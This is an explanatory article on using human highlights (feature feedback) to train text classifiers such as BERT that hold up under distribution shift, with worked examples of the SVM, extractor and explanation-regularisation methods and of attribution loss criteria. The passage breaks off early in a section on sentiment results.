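# Feature feedback for text classifiers under distribution shift: when marking the relevant words helps

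## What is feature feedback, and why test it on unfamiliar data?

Feature feedback is a kind of annotation for machine learning in which people mark the parts of an example that should, or should not, decide its label. The mark might be a box around an animal in a photograph, and in a text it is usually a highlight over some words. Developers use the marks only during training, hoping that the model will learn to rely on the right parts of new, unmarked examples.

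A text classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses them to compute a probability for each label. Since the late 2010s, developers have rarely trained classifiers from scratch. Instead, they start with a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the standard starting model for years. A model fine-tuned on labels alone is called a classify-only model and is the usual baseline in experiments on feature feedback.

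*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) includes a one-line film review with a negative label: "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." Someone justifying that label would highlight "lacks cohesion", and software would store the highlight as one digit per word: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The highlighted words are the human rationale. "Horror" gets a 0, yet it does predict a negative label in the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) reviews on which researchers commonly train, because horror films tend to get poor ratings. A classifier trained only on labels has no way to distinguish a verdict such as "lacks cohesion" from a genre such as "horror".

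Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, described this difficulty as one of credit assignment, because many features of a text could account for its label and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them did. They proposed that annotators mark the evidence, and their guidelines asked for the words and phrases that "would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it. One of the three annotated 1,800 reviews, marking about eight and a half passages in each. In a side study, four annotators agreed fairly well on where the evidence was but much less on how much of it to mark. Their averages ranged from 5 to 11 passages per review, though at least three quarters of each annotator's highlights overlapped with somebody else's.

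### Who marks, and what a mark means

Those annotators never saw a classifier at work and did not need to know how one represents a text. In the other common setting, people work with a model that has already been trained. Software computes an attribution for each word, a score that estimates how much the word influenced the model's prediction, and people review and correct these scores. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys work of this kind and describes an early example by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). Crowd workers inspected the word scores behind ten predictions of a newsgroup classifier and picked out words that should not have scored high. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, and they ran this cycle three times. One current name for the approach is explanatory interactive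 learning. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies it to images and distinguishes it from older interactive methods because people correct the explanation as well as the label.

Annotators who highlight words without looking at a model mark what matters for the task, but they cannot know which irrelevant words a model will rely on. People who correct attributions see the faults of one particular model, but only through an estimate of which words it used. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model used, and plausible if it makes intuitive sense to people. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful, and a person reviewing such an attribution will find nothing to correct.

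The marks also differ in meaning. Highlighting "lacks cohesion" marks it as relevant, while striking out "horror" marks it as irrelevant, which is the only kind of mark Ribeiro's crowd workers made. A word without a highlight may still be relevant, because the 2007 guidelines told annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim the plot summary. The usual encoding, as described in *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), nevertheless treats every token outside the highlight as unimportant. The paper also describes a task-level rationale, which takes less work than marking each text because one word list, such as a lexicon of sentiment words, determines the marks in all the training texts. Either kind of rationale can be used in explanation regularisation, which adds a penalty during training when the model's attributions differ from the human rationale.

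### A cue that stops working

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Test texts from the same source as the training texts are in-domain, while texts from a different source are out-of-domain, as restaurant reviews are for a classifier trained on film reviews. Shift is especially harmful to a classifier that relies on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. The words "horror" and "love" are examples. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that an IMDb review containing "love" has an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, but the word can also appear in a negative review, such as one that begins "I wanted to love this film". Punctuation can be spurious too. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, certain punctuation marks are more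 frequent in one topic only because of how its contributors happened to write.

A small calculation shows why training favours such features. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that each review contains two signals a learner could use. One is a spurious cue, such as genre, which points to the correct label in 90% of the training texts but in only 50% of texts elsewhere, no better than chance. The other is real evidence, the reviewer's own verdict, which points to the correct label in 80% of texts everywhere (irony and mixed opinions account for the rest). Suppose too that the two signals go wrong independently.

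A learner that can use only one of the two clues will take the cue, because it is right 90% of the time and the evidence only 80%. A learner that combines both in the statistically ideal way will still give the cue's answer on every text. It weights each clue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the cue and ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, for the evidence, so the cue outweighs the evidence whenever the two disagree.

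| Out of 100 texts | Training source | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and evidence both right | 72 | 40 |
| Only the cue right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the evidence right | 8 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| **Accuracy when following the cue** | 90% | 50% |
| **Accuracy when following the evidence** | 80% | 80% |

After the shift, this classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while a classifier that relied on the evidence would have stayed at 80%. The share of texts in which only the evidence points to the right label rises from 8% to 40%, and this classifier gets all of them wrong.

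In-domain test scores can't expose the fault, because held-out texts from the training source contain the same cue with the same 90% agreement. A bigger test set would only measure that 90% more precisely. In-domain scores also rank the two classifiers in the wrong order. If highlights moved a model entirely from the cue to the evidence, its in-domain accuracy would drop by ten points while its out-of-domain accuracy rose by thirty. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) suggest that when training on rationales brings no improvement in a real model, it may have steered the model away from dataset-specific shortcuts that had raised its original score. They add that the rationales may instead have been redundant, because the model already relied on similar cues.

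Highlights can easily be redundant in the toy case. If the cue agrees with the label in only 75% of the training texts, the learner relies more on the evidence even without highlights. Highlights are also redundant if the cue stays at 90% but each review contains two independent pieces of evidence, each right 80% of the time. When the two agree, their combined weight of about 2.8 exceeds the cue's, so the cue only breaks ties. That classifier scores about 93% on the training source and 80% elsewhere. Removing the cue would not improve accuracy elsewhere, since breaking ties at random also gives 80%. How much highlights can add therefore depends on how often a spurious cue overrides the evidence, which varies by dataset and model and is hard to guess in advance.

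### Three kinds of out-of-domain test

Most of the experiments concern two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the task above, a classifier decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. In natural language inference, it is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair from *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021), the premise is "a white dog drinks water on a mountainside" and the hypothesis is "there is a dog drinking water right now". The label is entailment, and annotators highlight words in both sentences.

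For either task, Joshi and colleagues set out three ways to test a classifier on data that differs from its training data. The simplest is to use an unseen dataset, which has the same task but texts from another source. They fine-tuned on snippets of film reviews and tested on Yelp restaurant reviews, Amazon product reviews and full-length film reviews. This test comes closest to how classifiers are used in practice, but its results are hard to diagnose because vocabulary, length and subject all change along with any spurious features the training set had.

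A contrast set is a more targeted test. People make small edits to existing test texts, usually so that the correct label changes. For example, "big dog" becomes "small dog", or "one dog" becomes "three dogs". The main score is contrast consistency, the share of originals for which the classifier correctly labels the original and all its edited versions. In the toy example, an edit would reverse the evidence and leave the cue in place, so a classifier that followed the cue would give the same answer both times and score zero. Real classifiers score much higher, but this stricter measure does show differences between them. One baseline in *ER-TEST*, without feature feedback, correctly labelled 88.4% of original IMDb reviews and 85.1% of the edited ones, but its consistency was 73.9%.

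Functional tests use templates instead of natural text. Testers fill in templates like "The service was not ___" to make many short examples that each test one ability, such as handling negation or ignoring a typo. The score is a failure rate. This method lets testers control exactly what varies, but it produces sentences that few people would write.

In practice, these categories overlap. Joshi and colleagues had no contrast sets or functional tests for the datasets they trained on, and making them was too expensive, so they used tests that other researchers had built from other sources. The functional tests for sentiment, for example, came from a dataset about flights. A classifier may do badly on them because it mishandles negation or just because it wasn't trained on text about airlines.

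### From a gain at home to a conjecture about elsewhere

Feature feedback is older than highlighting. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) traces it to a 1990 paper by Croft and Das. In 2005, Raghavan and colleagues had annotators judge which features were relevant to a task as a whole, outside any particular document. Zaidan and colleagues gave annotators an easier task, highlighting a relevant passage in the document they were reading. They used a support vector machine, a linear model, which in this case considered only which words occur in a review. On held-out reviews from the same collection, highlights raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of its errors.

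Feature feedback had less room to improve pretrained models. In the sentiment experiment of Pruthi and colleagues, BERT scored 93.1% in-domain when trained only to classify and 93.3% when it also learned from highlights. This is weak evidence against highlights, because the study aimed to extract evidence for readers and fewer than 5% of its reviews had any highlights. But other results were similar, and Katakkar and colleagues judged the benefits "negligible in the BERT era".

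They conjectured that researchers had been looking for the benefit of the marks in the wrong test set. One reason was that models trained on counterfactually augmented data, which pairs training texts with versions that people minimally edited to flip the label, had lost less accuracy out of domain than ordinary models. Another was an experiment that replaced words at random. Replacing words in the evidence passages lowered a classifier's accuracy both in and out of domain, whereas replacing words in the rest of the text often improved its accuracy out of domain, as one would expect if the spurious features were in the rest of the text.

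Later work partly supports the conjecture. Joshi and colleagues found that explanation regularisation barely changed in-domain scores but raised many out-of-domain ones. The gains have not been uniform. When Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned four small models to detect arguments, training on rationales raised BERT's F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 14% on unfamiliar topics and by 1% on familiar ones. The other three models showed no consistent gain on either. It is a separate question whether a model with better scores has come to rely on the marked words. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, still consider it unclear whether closer agreement with human rationales means that a model has changed how it makes decisions.

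## How does a highlighted word change what a classifier learns?

A highlight affects a classifier only after a developer turns it into a form the training algorithm can use. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the training texts. Researchers have used highlights in training in four main ways: as material for extra training examples, as a second thing for the model to predict, as a guide to which words the classifier receives, and as a target for the model's attributions.

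### Extra examples for a support vector machine

The support vector machine of Zaidan and colleagues is the easiest case to follow because it has a single weight for each word. It represents a review as a vector x with one entry for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. An entry is zero if its word does not occur in the review. The other entries are all equal, scaled so that x has length 1. To classify a review, the program multiplies each entry by the weight of its word and adds up the results. It classifies the review as positive if the total, w·x, is above zero and as negative if it is below zero.

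If the label y is +1 or −1, training looks for small weights that satisfy this condition for every review:

y (w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ

The slack ξ is never negative and measures how far a review falls short of the required margin of 1.

For each highlighted passage, the experimenters made a contrast example v by deleting that passage from the review. (Unlike the texts in a contrast set, v serves for training and does not get the opposite label.) A classifier that relies on the right words should be less sure about v than about the original, because v lacks some of the evidence. Zaidan and colleagues therefore added a second condition, in which μ is the required difference in confidence and ξ′ is another slack:

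y (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ (1 − ξ′)

Dividing both sides by μ gives y w·(x − v)/μ ≥ 1 − ξ′, which has the same form as the condition for an ordinary review. The vector (x − v)/μ can therefore join the training set as a pseudo-example with the label of the original review, and standard software can do the rest. The software minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ + C′ Σ ξ′

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, C is the cost of falling short on a review and C′ is the cost of falling short on a pseudo-example. If highlights are less reliable than labels, C′ should be lower than C. One detail needs care. The software adds an entry of 1 to every review, whose weight acts as a constant bias towards one label. Both x and v contain this entry, so the subtraction must leave a 0 there in the pseudo-example.

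The one-line review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" shows what the extra condition does. It has six different words, so each entry is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Deleting "lacks cohesion" and subtracting leaves 0.41 for "lacks", 0.41 for "cohesion" and 0 for every other word. (This works because the experimenters scaled v by the same factor as x. Scaling v to length 1 separately would have left small differences for the other four words.)

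Suppose μ is 1 and there is no bias. The review reaches its margin if its six weights add up to −2.45 or less, and an ordinary support vector machine may get much of that total from "horror". The pseudo-example reaches its margin only if the weights of "lacks" and "cohesion" alone add up to −2.45 or less. Once they do, the review can reach its margin without any contribution from "horror", and the term ‖w‖² penalizes unnecessary weight. With μ at 0.5, the two highlighted words would have to supply only half of the review's margin.

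The highlight thus lowers the weight of "horror" indirectly. Nothing forces that weight to zero, and it can stay large if it helps classify other reviews. Some highlighted words also have no effect on the calculation, because the vectors in the 2007 experiment record only whether a word occurs. If "boring" appears both in a highlighted passage and elsewhere in the review, deleting the passage leaves its entry unchanged. Katakkar and colleagues later repeated the method with word counts, which avoid this problem. They made five pseudo-examples per review by deleting randomly chosen highlights, and set C, C′ and μ to 1 instead of tuning them.

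Zaidan and colleagues also trained an ordinary support vector machine on the highlighted passages alone. It did worse than one trained on whole reviews, and worse even than one trained on reviews with the highlights deleted. The unmarked text evidently contained much that helped classify the test reviews. But the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so some of what helped may have been spurious cues.

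Deleting the highlighted words suits a model that only tracks which words occur. If a model also uses grammatical structure, deleting a phrase leaves a broken sentence that may produce odd features, so Zaidan and colleagues suggested replacing the words with a neutral placeholder. Their harder example was an image of the digit 8. Someone might highlight the crossing because it distinguishes an 8 from a 0, but painting over it would create new shapes.

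*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) describes a method that needs no deletion. It models how an annotator who knows the correct weights would choose what to highlight, with some randomness. Training then looks for weights that make both the labels and the highlights probable. Weights that rely on "horror" to explain the labels would make a highlight on "lacks cohesion" improbable, so training disfavours them.

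### A second task for the same encoder

Pruthi and colleagues took their inspiration from that model but reversed its aim, using labels to help predict highlights. Their method, classify-and-extract, still lets highlights influence the classifier, because one network learns both tasks. It splits the probability of a label y and a string of marks e, given a text x, into two factors:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

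The first factor needs only a label, so training can use it on every text. The second also needs highlights, which only a few texts have.

The shared part of the network is a BERT encoder, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the whole text. A small label head computes the label probabilities, and a tagger predicts the marks. The tagger is a linear-chain conditional random field, a model that scores an entire string of 0s and 1s instead of each token separately. For the six words of the horror review there are 64 possible strings, and the correct one is 000011. A string's score depends on how well each token's vector fits its mark and how well each mark fits the one before it. To get the string's probability, the tagger exponentiates this score and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all 64 strings. Because the score includes neighbouring marks, the tagger can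 learn that a 1 often follows another 1, since people highlight phrases.

The tagger has a separate set of token weights for each label, so it can treat "brilliant" as likely evidence in a positive review and unlikely evidence in a negative one. It can also run on a mixed review once for each label to pick out the praise and the complaints separately.

If the tagger misses "cohesion" during training, the correction passes back into the encoder and changes the vectors that the label head also uses. The encoder learns to represent the difference between evidence and other text, but the label head doesn't have to use that difference. It can keep relying on whatever the vectors encode about "horror" without raising the loss. The highlights therefore constrain the label head less than they constrain the support vector machine, where the highlighted words themselves have to supply part of the margin.

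The results in Pruthi and colleagues' paper fit this reading. Learning the labels improved highlighting. On film reviews, the F1 score for predicting the marks rose from 42.6 for a tagger trained alone to 45.4 for the joint model, and to 46.3 when the tagger also used the predicted label. There was little sign that learning to highlight improved classification. In a second experiment, on detecting propaganda in news sentences, a BERT model trained only to classify reached an F1 score of 65.8, while the joint versions scored between 64.1 and 65.8. Marks were as scarce there as in the film reviews, so more of them might have helped more.

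### A filter between the text and the classifier

Extract-then-classify makes the restriction explicit by giving the classifier only some of the words. Jain and colleagues trained three models separately. A support model learns to predict labels from whole texts, but is used only to produce attributions, which an extractor uses to select words. A predictor then learns the labels from the selected words alone, and at test time it still receives only the words the extractor selects.

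Suppose the extractor may keep two of the six words in the horror review, and the support model's attributions are 0.02 for "a", 0.40 for "horror", 0.03 for "movie", 0.05 for "that", 0.30 for "lacks" and 0.20 for "cohesion". One rule keeps the two words with the highest scores, "horror" and "lacks". Another keeps the adjacent pair with the highest total, "lacks cohesion", at 0.50. Jain and colleagues tried both. For datasets with human highlights, they kept the same share of words as people had highlighted on average, which was about 30% of a film review.

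Neither rule uses human highlights. To include them, a developer trains the extractor as a tagger that imitates the rule's selections and adds a loss for disagreement with the highlights. This loss is binary cross-entropy, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gave to the annotator's choice. If the extractor gives "horror" a 90% chance of selection and the annotator left it unmarked, the loss for that word is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a 10% chance, the loss is about 0.1. If training succeeds in making the extractor leave out "horror", the predictor cannot learn to connect that word with the label.

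Jain and colleagues tested this addition on two tasks. It helped slightly on questions about the results of clinical trials and did not help on a reading-comprehension task. Both tests were in-domain, where removing a spurious cue may well lower the score, as the toy calculation in the previous section showed.

A strict filter can also remove evidence. On film reviews averaging 728 words, a predictor that received 30% of the text had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model that received all of it. On film-review snippets averaging 17 words, the extractor kept 20%, or three or four words, and the best score was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text. Long reviews tolerate the loss because their evidence is repeated. In a test with human readers, people who saw only a random continuous passage containing 30% of a review gave the correct label 84% of the time. They reached 92%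 with the best continuous extracts and 99% with human highlights.

The models are trained separately because of problems with training them together. In 2016, Lei and colleagues trained an extractor and a predictor jointly by trial and error, in which the extractor samples selections and the predictor's errors show which ones worked. When Jain and colleagues reran that method on the short snippets, the score varied between 0.49 and 0.83 depending only on the random starting point. Joint training can also teach the extractor to signal the label through its selections. Pruthi and colleagues point out that in one related method, an extractor that can select single tokens could pick a full stop from each positive review and a comma from each negative one. The predictor could then score well using only the punctuation. Separate training does not reward such a code, because the predictor's success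 does not affect the extractor.

Even so, words that the extractor leaves out can affect the prediction. The extractor and the support model read the whole text, so "horror" may affect which other words the extractor selects. Jain and colleagues guarantee that the predictor used only the extract, but they acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why the extractor selected those words.

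### A penalty on attributions

Explanation regularisation leaves the text intact and needs no tagger. It adds a term to the loss that depends on how the model reached its prediction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a version for neural networks based on input gradients. An input gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. If a small increase in the entry for "horror" sharply raises the probability of a negative label, the gradient for "horror" is large. Their loss has three parts:

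label loss + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

In the middle term, ŷ is the predicted probability of each class. The inner sum runs over the classes, and the outer sum runs over every feature of every training example. The mask A is 1 where someone has marked a feature as irrelevant to that example and 0 elsewhere, so it is the reverse of a highlight. The setting λ₁ controls the strength of the penalty. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights θ small.

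Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. They explained that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient, and that nobody knows in advance how large it should be. For example, in logistic regression with two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability p for a feature with weight w is p(1 − p)w. This is 0.25w when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01w when p is 0.99, although the feature matters to the model just as much. For an irrelevant feature, the gradient should be zero whatever the value of p.

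The same calculation suggests why the formula contains logarithms. A penalty on the gradient of p would almost vanish on texts that the model classifies confidently, even when that confidence comes from a spurious cue. In the two-class model, the gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p)w, which is zero at p = 0.5 and close to the full weight, in size, when p is near 0 or 1. Penalizing this gradient therefore affects mainly confident predictions. Ross and colleagues' stated reason for the choice was that it performed best.

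Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the mask marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digit images. In another test, they merged measurements of iris flowers with data on breast tumours. An unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test data, but a network penalised for using those measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

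They had planted these cues themselves, so they knew exactly where to put the mask. An annotator of real reviews does not know which words are spurious. If the mask covers everything outside the highlights, it covers most of the text. Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that shrinking all input gradients can improve a network's performance on new data without any human marks. Part of a gain from such a mask could therefore have nothing to do with what people highlighted. The 2017 paper included a text dataset of newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity, but it did not test human marks on those posts.

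Choosing λ₁ is awkward too. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. If those data contain the same cue as the training data, this procedure favours a penalty too weak to stop the model from relying on it. Ross and colleagues recommended raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are about equal. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value left the model no better than random guessing. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless used in-domain development data to tune their settings.

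Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no annotation. They trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained again. Repeating this produced a series of classifiers that relied on different features. On the digit images, the second network already recovered normal accuracy, though some later ones used the grey squares again. An expert would still have to decide which classifier to trust.

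### Which attributions the penalty uses

Later work uses a more general form, in which the penalty compares the attributions with the human rationale:

loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The attribution method used in the explanation loss is called the guided attribution. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz note in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) that it must be differentiable, so that training can compute how each weight affects the attributions, and that it must use little enough time and memory to run throughout training. The second requirement rules out many methods. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) explains a prediction by altering the text many times and fitting a simple model to the results. In Ross and colleagues' timings on a laptop, LIME took 2.59 seconds per newsgroup post and input gradients took 0.00052 seconds. At those speeds, one pass through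 25,000 such texts would take about 18 hours with LIME and 13 seconds with gradients.

Plain input gradients do not suit modern language models well, because these models represent a word as a vector of several hundred numbers, none of which means anything to an annotator. Input-times-gradient reduces them to one score per word by multiplying each number in the vector by its gradient and adding up the products. If a word's vector were (2, −1) and its gradients (0.5, 0.3), the score would be 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The score estimates how much the word adds to the model's score for a label, compared with a vector of zeros in its place. It is only a linear approximation, but it needs only one backward pass through the network.

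Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the model already produces them. BERT belongs to a family of networks called transformers, which revise every token's vector in a series of layers. In each layer, a token's new vector includes a mixture of information from all the tokens, and the attention weights are each token's share of that mixture, adding up to 1. The label head usually takes as input the vector of a special token at the start of the text, so a word's attribution is its share in that token's mixture, typically in the last layer. Each layer has several sets of these weights, one per attention head, and Ferreira and colleagues averaged over them.

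*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that guides one attention head in the eighth layer of BERT. The researchers trained the model on social-media posts that annotators had labelled normal, offensive or hateful. A word counted as highlighted if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale for the post had marked it. The penalty had a weight of 10 and applied only to offensive and hateful posts with highlights, presumably because a normal post has no offending words to mark. Guiding other heads, or layers from the sixth to the eleventh, gave similar results.

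Attention is hard to interpret as a measure of a word's influence. Jain and colleagues point out that by the last layer, the vector at the position of "superb" may contain information from any other word. A model can therefore attend to "superb" and still use the director's name. Ferreira and colleagues found signs that models do avoid the penalty this way.

The third option is a learned extractor, a model trained to produce the attributions. Joshi and colleagues used UNIREX, which can be trained to produce scores that are both plausible and faithful, but they left out the training for faithfulness to save computation. That left little to tie the scores to what the classifier used, which they suggest may be why these versions did worse than the others on several datasets.

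### How to measure the mismatch

The penalty also needs a criterion, a formula that turns the difference between attributions and highlights into a number. For example, an annotator might highlight "superb" in the positively labeled text "Spielberg film is superb", which gives the human mask (0, 0, 0, 1). A classifier that has learned that reviews of Spielberg's films are usually positive might have attributions of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2).

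Write r for a word's mark, a for its attribution and n for the number of words. The absolute error is the average gap between the two:

(1/n) Σ |a − r| = (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.40

The squared error squares each gap before averaging:

(1/n) Σ (a − r)² = (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64)/4 = 0.255

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two as if they were probability distributions. Unmarked words contribute nothing to the sum, so only "superb" counts:

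(1/n) Σ r ln(r/a) = ln(1/0.2)/4 ≈ 0.40

The order loss compares each highlighted word with m, the highest attribution of any unmarked word, and charges only for highlighted words that score lower:

Σ (min(a/m − 1, 0))² = (0.2/0.6 − 1)² ≈ 0.44

The order loss sums over only the highlighted words. The next table applies the four criteria to this case and three alternatives.

| Attributions for "Spielberg film is superb" | Absolute | Squared | KL | Order |
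|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "Spielberg": (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.255 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Spread out, "superb" lowest: (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.214 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| "Superb" just ahead: (0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.28) | 0.36 | 0.173 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Mostly "superb": (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 |

All four criteria give the lowest loss, or tie for it, when most of the attribution falls on "superb", but they differ on the other cases. Absolute error is the same in the first two rows because, when attributions add up to 1 and only one word is highlighted, it depends only on that word's share, not on whether the rest is concentrated on one suspicious name or spread over the sentence. It also pushes equally hard on every word whose score differs from its mark, however small the gap. Squared error pushes in proportion to the gap, so it acts much more strongly on "Spielberg"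 at 0.6 than on "film" at 0.1. It adds little penalty when many unmarked words each get a little attribution, which may be reasonable, since annotators leave out words that matter somewhat.

KL divergence penalizes a model most when a highlighted word has almost no attribution, because the logarithmic term grows without limit as the score approaches zero. It does not directly penalize attribution on unmarked words. This makes no difference with attention, because the weights add up to 1 and the weight on "superb" can rise only if the weights on other words fall. But if scores can rise independently, a model could bring the KL divergence to zero by giving every word the maximum score of 1.

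The order loss comes from *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021), which argues against lowering the scores of all unmarked words, since some may be important. The loss requires only that highlighted words score higher than unmarked ones. Checking every pair would take k(n − k) comparisons for a text of n words with k highlights, or 32,400 for a 600-word review with 60 highlighted words. Comparing each highlighted word only with the highest-scoring unmarked word reduces that to 60.

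The order loss can be zero even when the model gives little weight to a highlighted word that carries no evidence. If the annotator had marked "is superb" and the attributions were (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), absolute and squared error would push the attribution for "is" towards 1, but the order loss would already be zero because "is" scores no lower than any unmarked word. The weakness of this criterion is that the penalty is also zero in the third row of the table, where "superb" is barely ahead and the model still relies heavily on "Spielberg".

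Joshi and colleagues tested two further criteria, but as they define them, neither adds much. Their Huber loss switches from squared to absolute error when the error exceeds 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the error never exceeds 1 and the loss is always half the squared error. Their cross-entropy formula leaves out the usual term for unmarked words. Without that term, it differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the model, so training has the same effect with either.

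Absolute error did best overall in their sentiment experiments, which they attribute to a good balance between strictness and leniency. The formulas only partly support this explanation. Absolute error is stricter than the order loss, but it is no more lenient than squared error at the same λ, because for scores between 0 and 1 a gap is never smaller than its square.

The scale of the mask also matters. If an annotator highlights five words, attention cannot give each of them a weight of 1, because the weights add up to 1. Ferreira and colleagues therefore divided the mask by the number of highlighted words when they used attention, which makes the target 0.2 for each of the five. For input-times-gradient, they left the mask at 0 and 1. Eilertsen and colleagues used the undivided mask with attention, so for a 20-word post with five highlighted words, their squared error cannot fall below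 0.16, even if all the attention goes to those five words.

Long texts with few highlights cause another problem when scores need not add up to 1. If 30 of 600 words are highlighted, giving every word a score of zero produces a mean absolute or squared error of only 0.05. Most terms in the penalty then push scores down.

### Separate marks or one list

The explanation loss works the same way whether the mask comes from an annotator who read the text or from a word list. In a task-level rationale, every listed word gets a 1 and all other words get a 0. Joshi and colleagues built such masks from two published sentiment lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet. Developers can also reverse the scheme by listing words that the model should ignore and giving those a 0.

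The two kinds of mask can treat the same word differently. In a negative review that begins "I wanted to love this film", a sentiment lexicon marks "love" as relevant, and the penalty raises its attribution. An annotator who has to justify the negative label would leave "love" unmarked or highlight the whole phrase. Ross and colleagues objected more generally to using one mask for all examples, because many features matter only in a particular context. But a lexicon contains words that express sentiment in any domain, whereas highlights on film reviews also include words that are useful mainly for films. Joshi and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason for some of the lexicon's good results.

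Some texts may also contain no words from the list, which leaves a mask of zeros. Such a mask has no effect under KL divergence or the order loss, since both sum only over highlighted words. Absolute and squared error would still push all the attributions towards zero, but attention weights cannot all be zero. It is therefore safer to switch the penalty off for these texts, as Eilertsen and colleagues do for posts without highlights.

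### What runs on a new text

The methods differ in how many components they must run on new, unmarked texts, and in whether anything still prevents a spurious word from affecting the predicted label.

| Method | What runs on a new text | Words that can affect the label |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with pseudo-examples | One weighted sum | Any word with a nonzero weight |
| Classify-and-extract | Encoder and label head, plus the tagger if a reader wants to see evidence | Any word |
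| Extract-then-classify | Extractor and predictor, plus the support model if the extractor is a rule applied to its scores | Extracted words directly, others through the selection |
| Explanation regularisation | The classifier alone | Any word |

Extract-then-classify takes the most computation to run, since each text passes through at least two BERT-sized models, but its filter continues to work on new texts. A classifier trained with explanation regularisation takes no more computation to run than a classify-only model, because the attributions are used only to compute the training penalty, but it has no filter. If a review from another source begins with "Spielberg", the network processes the name like any other word, and the name's effect depends on whether the weights learned from the marked training texts also keep its influence low in the new review.

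## Do highlights help sentiment classifiers on reviews from other sources?

Highlights usually raise accuracy, but only by a few points, and with some training methods accuracy falls. The evidence comes mainly from experiments by Katakkar and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues. Both teams trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on reviews of restaurants and products, and on film reviews of a different kind. Katakkar and colleagues trained on long film reviews and used short snippets as one of their tests, while Joshi and colleagues did the reverse with much the same two collections.

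### Training on 1,200 long film reviews

Katakkar and colleagues used the collection of film reviews to which Zaidan and colleagues added highlights in 2007. The collection's 200 test reviews have no highlights, so they split the other 1,800 into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. They fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA, a similar language model from 2020, in three ways: on labels alone, with classify-and-extract, and with extract-then-classify. They ran every experiment with five random seeds. The models' input limit was 512 tokens, and reviews in this collection average more than 700 words, so the end of a typical review was cut off.

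Some of the five outside test sets differ from the training data much more than others. Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and tweets cover subjects other than films. SST-2 still concerns films but consists of short snippets. CRD consists of film reviews that people rewrote to reverse their sentiment, so it is closer to a contrast set than to a new source. A classifier trained with highlights correctly labelled one outside text in which a customer complains that "using quicken is a frustrating experience each time i fire it up". Quicken is accounting software, so the classifier can use the word "frustrating" here but not what it learned specifically about films.

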